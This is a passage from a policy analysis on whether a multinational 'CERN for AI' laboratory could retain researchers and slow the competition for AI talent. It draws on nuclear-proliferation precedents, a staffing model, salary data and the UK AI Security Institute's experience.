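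Clearances do not always keep unreliable people out. Fuchs spied while working at the centre of Los Alamos, and Khan's intentions may have changed after he started work. Nonproarchive argues that the Dutch vetting system was designed to protect classified information in general and could not be relied on to prevent nuclear proliferation. It also criticises the lack of continuing checks. An AI laboratory could review its staff regularly, but this would cost more than a single check and might feel intrusive. The laboratory would also lose good candidates whose governments could not supply the necessary records or whose clearances took too long.

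The limits would work better together than separately. A laboratory could give a few hundred people access to its most valuable methods, pay them well to stay and require a waiting period before they worked elsewhere. Other staff could come and go freely. This would keep recruitment costs down, but member countries would bring home mostly the less sensitive skills. If they had joined to build their own frontier models, they might press for places in the restricted group.

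### Staff who return to their own countries

These limits are weakest when a researcher goes home to work for her own government. In 1981, Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan but issued no arrest warrant because they could not have him extradited. Dawn reported that Ruud Lubbers, the economy minister in 1975, later told a radio programme that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so the agency could follow him and learn more. Even governments that noticed the problem did not necessarily agree on how to respond.

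The United States had a similar difficulty with Britain. It could stop sharing new information after 1946, but it could not make British scientists forget what they had learned. The scientists who helped write the manual were working for their own government, so British officials had good reason to help them. Vetting would not have solved this, because a person can be loyal to her country and still use what she learned abroad.

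A joint AI laboratory could withhold part of each researcher's pay until a waiting period ended. This might influence someone considering a private job, but a determined government could cover the loss. If the laboratory withheld €500,000 per person, a government could compensate twenty returning engineers for €10 million, or 1 percent of the cost of a €1 billion national AI project.

The laboratory's treaty could place the duty on member governments instead. Each government might promise not to employ returning staff on a competing frontier model for two years, and to let inspectors check its largest computing centres. Physics Today recommended that countries report more about where nuclear scientists train and work, and an AI treaty could require a similar register. Verifying who was on the payroll would be easier than verifying what advice they gave. For example, a government could list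 an engineer as a university lecturer while she spent most afternoons helping the national project.

Governments would have more reason to keep such a promise if breaking it meant losing access to chips or to the laboratory's next model. The threat would be strongest against a country that depended on the others for both. A member with its own chip supply would lose less by breaking the treaty, and it could offer its returning engineers the equipment they needed to continue working.

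## Whether such a laboratory would slow the competition for AI researchers

Frontier developers compete for the same small group of researchers. Each has reason to fear that if it slows down, its rivals will get ahead and its best people will leave to join them. A CERN for AI might reduce the bidding for researchers or the pressure for speed that comes from it, but one can fall while the other rises. If the laboratory hired half the researchers at the leading companies, research at those companies would slow, but they would probably bid even harder for the other half.

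### Four ways to slow the race

The laboratory could slow the competition most directly by hiring people who would otherwise work for the competing companies, but it would then be another bidder for them. In July 2025, Meta offered researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join a new laboratory, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI then began to raise its own pay after losing valued employees to Meta. Companies might respond to a rich public laboratory in the same way, and taxpayers would then be helping to push up researchers' pay.

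Hiring researchers away from companies does little good if they soon go back, so the laboratory would also have to retain them. However, any laboratory with turnover trains new people, whom companies can hire. A larger supply of trained researchers should lower salaries and ease the bidding, but it would also give companies more staff and let them move faster.

A joint laboratory could also make governments less afraid of falling behind. A country with a share in good joint models has less reason to pay for a national champion or to excuse its companies from safety rules. However, the researchers it sends to the laboratory may come home able to build a rival.

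Finally, the laboratory could make companies more cautious. A researcher who has worked where a bad test result stops a training run may expect the same of her next employer. She can bring that expectation to a company only if she leaves the laboratory, so keeping researchers out of the competition conflicts with using them to change how companies behave.

### What the loss of 300 researchers would do

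If a public laboratory hired 300 of the 1,000 researchers at competing companies, the companies' research output would fall by about 10 percent, assuming output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.3 (0.7^0.3 ≈ 0.9). The loss would be much smaller than 30 percent because the companies would keep all their chips, so each remaining researcher could run more experiments.

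Now let the laboratory release 100 newly trained people at the end of each year, all of whom join the companies.

| Year | Researchers at the companies | Output compared with no laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 90% |
| 2 | 800 | 94% |
| 3 | 900 | 97% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,100 | 103% |
| 8 | 1,400 | 111% |

The companies' headcount recovers after three years. By then they have lost about a fifth of a year's output, which puts them roughly ten weeks behind where they would have been. If the laboratory continued in this way, the companies would catch up early in the eighth year and then move ahead.

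The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption. With 0.7, which would suit research that depends more on people than on chips, the initial loss would be 22 percent. If the 300 had done half the useful work, the companies would lose about 19 percent of their output even with an exponent of 0.3. If each newly trained person contributed half as much as an experienced one, the companies would need six years to recover instead of three.

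The example also assumes that the companies lose researchers evenly, which might not happen with a real laboratory. If all 300 came from one company with 400 researchers, its output would fall by about a third while its rivals lost nothing. Researchers are easiest to hire from a struggling company, so the laboratory could eliminate a weak competitor without slowing the leader.

### If AI does more of the research

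If Anthropic is right that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, headcount may soon be a poor guide to output. How this affects the example depends on how AI and people work together.

Losing people matters less if AI systems act as extra researchers. If companies had 1,000 human researchers and AI systems equivalent to another 1,000, they would lose 300 out of 2,000, and their output would fall by 5 percent. With AI systems equivalent to 9,000 researchers, output would fall by less than 1 percent. But if AI instead makes every researcher five times as productive, losing 300 people would still reduce total research effort by 30 percent and output by 10 percent.

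Human researchers could become more important for a while. If AI runs the experiments but only experienced researchers can choose good projects and notice bad results, a company that lost most of those researchers might have plenty of AI labour but struggle to direct it. A laboratory that wanted to slow the race would then need to recruit perhaps a few dozen specific people, who would also be the most expensive to hire.

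Some researchers already expect AI to weaken their position. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that they think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out. This gives them a reason to take the highest offer now, which would make recruitment harder for a public laboratory that opens in 2027. Recruitment may be easier a few years later, but by then the laboratory's hiring might make little difference to the companies.

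### Whether a public laboratory could afford them

CFG's 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, budgets for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. That is €4.5 billion over three years, a seventh of the laboratory's total cost. The €500,000 is a personnel cost, so it presumably covers pensions and employers' taxes as well as salaries.

This would be good pay for most jobs in the laboratory and would overlap with what frontier companies pay many of their engineers. In 2025, Levels, a pay-tracking website, listed pay of $186,000 to $3.2 million for AI engineers at Meta and about $212,000 to $2.5 million for those at OpenAI. But the average at a leading company may be well above CFG's figure. An unsigned page on Pulse puts stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million per employee, though this is weak evidence.

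The gap is far wider for the most sought-after people. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions* reports that Google DeepMind has offered top researchers $20 million a year. Wired reported that Meta had hired AI executives on packages worth as much as $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. A Meta spokesman called such statements false and said people had misrepresented the company's packages.

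CFG's staff budget of €1.5 billion a year would cover fewer than 100 people at $20 million each, or the 300 researchers in the example at €5 million each, with nothing left for anyone else. Paying a few leaders much more than other staff looks more feasible. If 50 leaders cost €10 million each, the laboratory would have about €339,000 for each of the other 2,950 staff. With 100 leaders at that price, it would have only about €172,000 for each of the rest, and would struggle to hire good engineers. Politicians might also find it hard to defend paying a public employee €10 million.

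Besides money, Axios lists computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to choose a technical approach as attractions for researchers. CFG argues that academics have moved to companies largely to test their ideas on a larger scale. Its plan includes 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, or about 67 for each member of staff. CFG thought this would be competitive by 2026, but noted that companies were planning much larger clusters for later years. EFAI, with computing time equivalent to about 11,400 chips, could not make nearly as strong an offer.

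A European laboratory could save money by hiring people before the companies did. CFG reports that only 71 percent of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe go on to work there, and that more than 13 percent leave for the United States. Hiring some of them straight after their doctorates would reduce the companies' supply of recruits without the laboratory having to outbid them for leading researchers. The effect would take years, because a company loses much less when it misses out on a new graduate than when it loses someone who already leads its model training.

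### What Britain has managed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has recruited well while paying far less than AI companies. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which houses AISI, advertised a research scientist job there for £85,000 plus a pension contribution of £24,624.

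The AI Security Institute (AISI) also offers early access to several frontier models, ample computing power and research free from product pressure, according to its *Careers* page. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes coordination as important and under-resourced. A joint international laboratory could appeal to others who want to work on coordination.

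AISI also needed exceptions from normal hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the specialists AISI wanted usually expect to start work within a week of applying. The commission let AISI hire a small number of them without open competition, on agreed conditions, and later raised the limit. A CERN for AI would be owned by several governments, so it might need such an exception from each of them, or one in its founding rules.

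It is harder to tell how well AISI keeps its staff. Its careers page lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the founding director had moved to a more senior government post. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that AISI appointed another new director in August 2026. These few departures don't establish a turnover rate, and people on a tour of duty expect to leave. But Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that several AISI employees went on sick leave because of stress while AISI was testing unreleased models on a tight schedule.

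Private companies with far more money also have trouble keeping people. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded, lost 13 of its 42 original staff in little more than a year, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*. Several left around the time they could keep their first shares, which usually happens after twelve months. If CFG's laboratory lost staff at that rate, it would lose more than 900 of its 3,000 people each year, compared with 600 in the turnover model's five-year case. Thinking Machines is one small company, so its rate may be unusually high. But a public laboratory would have no shares to offer, and interesting work alone might not keep people.

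AISI's experience suggests that a public laboratory could attract 100 or 200 excellent researchers at well below market pay. CFG's plan needs 3,000 people, although many of them would not be frontier researchers. Too few people would probably be willing to give up millions of dollars to take these jobs, and AISI and other public bodies would be trying to hire the same ones.

### Governments that fear falling behind

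A joint laboratory could reduce bidding for researchers among its own members. Suppose seven European countries would otherwise each set up a national laboratory and hire 100 researchers. A joint laboratory that hired 300 would reduce total demand by 400. If none of the countries would have built its own laboratory, the joint one would increase demand by 300. Europe is probably closer to the second case, since few of its governments could pay for a serious frontier project alone.

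The seven governments behind EFAI do not seem to have founded it to slow the AI race. According to Telecompaper, it is part of an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Mediafax's *Macron adună opt giganți industriali europeni într-o alianță pentru inteligența artificială* reports that, after the summit where the governments launched EFAI, Emmanuel Macron said Europe could win the race and wanted to. He was speaking about a separate alliance of eight companies, but there is little sign that the new laboratory had made him less eager to compete.

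Britain's recent experience helps explain this attitude. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI had said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The British AI minister then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on any arrangement lasting.

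A joint laboratory could ease the worry about losing access to American models if its treaty guaranteed every member access to the laboratory's models, and if those were good enough that members did not feel they needed better ones. If the laboratory's best model was a year behind, a defence ministry would still want an American one and would still worry about losing it. A laboratory at the frontier would reassure its members more, but it would also alarm non-members more.

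### Caution that travels with staff

Researchers move between companies so often that new habits could spread quickly. Axios describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem in which companies hire from the same small pool. In the summer of 2026, for example, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Someone who learned careful testing at a public laboratory could easily work at two companies within a few years.

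But the companies already employ cautious people. According to Kommersant, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly warned that their employers are playing with humanity's future. The newspaper attributes much of the problem to competition, which pushes companies to release products before anyone has enough time to check them. A hundred cautious newcomers among 1,000 researchers might improve the tests, but a chief executive who expected a rival to release first could still overrule them.

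A laboratory that pays less than the companies will mostly attract people who care about something other than money, and many of them will care about safety. Ho and colleagues worried that such a laboratory would draw safety researchers out of frontier companies, and low pay would make this more likely. The companies would then lose some of the people most willing to object to a risky release. A laboratory that matched company pay would attract a wider range of people but could afford far fewer of them.

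Short secondments might avoid much of this loss. A company could lend a researcher to the laboratory for a year and then take her back, so she would keep her position and influence at the company. Secondments would do almost nothing to reduce the companies' research staff, but researchers have to return to their companies to spread caution there.

### Open, tiered and closed laboratories as dampers

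| | Open | Tiered | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking researchers out of the race | Few, since most visitors keep their jobs | Possibly hundreds, if the pay is good enough | Most of them, but only with a merger or a ban |
| Keeping them out | Weak, because rotation sends people back | Stronger in the upper tier | Strong while non-compete clauses hold |
| Reducing governments' fear | Weak, because rivals can read the same results | Moderate, if full members get good models | Strong for members, but outsiders may fear more |
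| Spreading caution | Many leavers, with little frontier experience | Some experienced leavers from the upper tier | Strong inside, with few leavers to carry it out |

An open laboratory would do little to slow the competition for AI researchers. CLAIRE's rotation would send trained people back to universities, and some would then join companies. It would not intensify the competition much either, since most of its visitors would come from universities and it would rarely offer top salaries. Governments can still want such a laboratory to spread know-how, but slowing the companies is not a convincing reason to build one.

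CFG's tiered laboratory would compete more directly with the companies for researchers. Its upper tier could keep several hundred experienced people for years, if it found the money to attract them. But CFG also wants the laboratory to produce new companies and license its models to existing ones. If the laboratory succeeded, more employers would be looking for the same researchers.

A closed project has the most potential to slow the competition for researchers, but it could also fail in the most ways. MAGIC could end most of the bidding for frontier specialists, because a ban on other frontier work would leave rival companies with little use for them. Without the ban, the project would be another bidder for the same people.

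### The laboratory governments would build and the one that would help

The forum post that dismisses a CERN for AI as a distraction argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, would probably do little for safety. A version that combined a pause with a merger of the leading companies' work would help, but it probably won't happen. The post also argues that a research centre without power over companies would not change their incentives. It therefore recommends that governments agree now on what AI developers must not do, and then set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

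The labour example supports the first half of the dilemma. A catch-up laboratory that hired 300 frontier researchers would delay the companies by about ten weeks, and EFAI is unlikely to hire nearly that many. The pay figures support the second half, because people with valuable shares have a strong reason to oppose a merger. Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Indian Express, and buying it alone would cost more than twenty times CFG's entire three-year budget. Governments could hire the companies as contractors instead, as Forethought proposes, but their owners would still have to accept limits on a very profitable business.

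However, the proposed solution itself gives governments a reason to build the modest laboratory. Inspectors need to know what a frontier training run looks like and where a company might hide one. AISI employs some of the best model testers in any government, yet its researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. People could learn this by working at a catch-up laboratory. If 100 people left it each year and 20 of them became inspectors, an inspection body would have 100 inspectors after five years, about as many as AISI has technical staff.

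This would help with safety but wouldn't slow the competition for researchers, so it answers only part of the objection. The companies could also hire the inspectors away. A government that wanted only 100 inspectors could train them more cheaply by paying companies to teach them, although it might not want inspectors who had learned everything from the companies they would inspect.

The author's view assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. AISI's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If so, governments could enforce every existing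 safety method and still not be safe. A public laboratory could work on better methods even if it didn't slow any companies.

### Whether the calls to slow down change the odds

By the end of 2026, the merged project seemed slightly more likely because several company leaders had begun to ask for a slower pace. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

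None of these steps requires a joint laboratory. Each company would keep its researchers, shares and secrets, and would agree only to move more slowly or let outsiders monitor its work, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a merger. If such an agreement worked, it would also remove one of the main arguments for merging, since the companies would already have slowed down.

Governments have not asked for a merger either. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Burnham offered other countries AISI's expertise and wants a G20 agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027. All of this could happen while the companies kept hiring from one another.

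An agreement on pace would still make a joint project easier to start. If a company expects its rivals to slow down, it risks less by lending some of its best people to them or to a shared laboratory. It would also have less reason to pay enormous sums for one more researcher. Companies could not promise to stop hiring one another's staff, because competition law in the United States and Europe generally forbids such agreements. A government-backed project could bring researchers together without a no-hire agreement.

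The laboratory could begin by borrowing researchers from AI companies. If six leading developers each lent 20 researchers for two years to study how to control advanced models, the project would have 120 experienced people, more than most public bodies could recruit. If the six employed 1,000 researchers between them, their own output would fall by about 12 percent. None would gain much on the others, because each would have given up the same number of people, and all 120 would return with some experience of working with their competitors on safety.

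This project would be far smaller in scope than the merger described in the forum post, but it would test whether the leaders who call for a slower pace will give up anything to get it. Its researchers would need to study models from several companies in one place. An international version would require the American government to let foreign researchers work closely with those models for two years, a larger concession than the testing access Britain had to negotiate for in the autumn.
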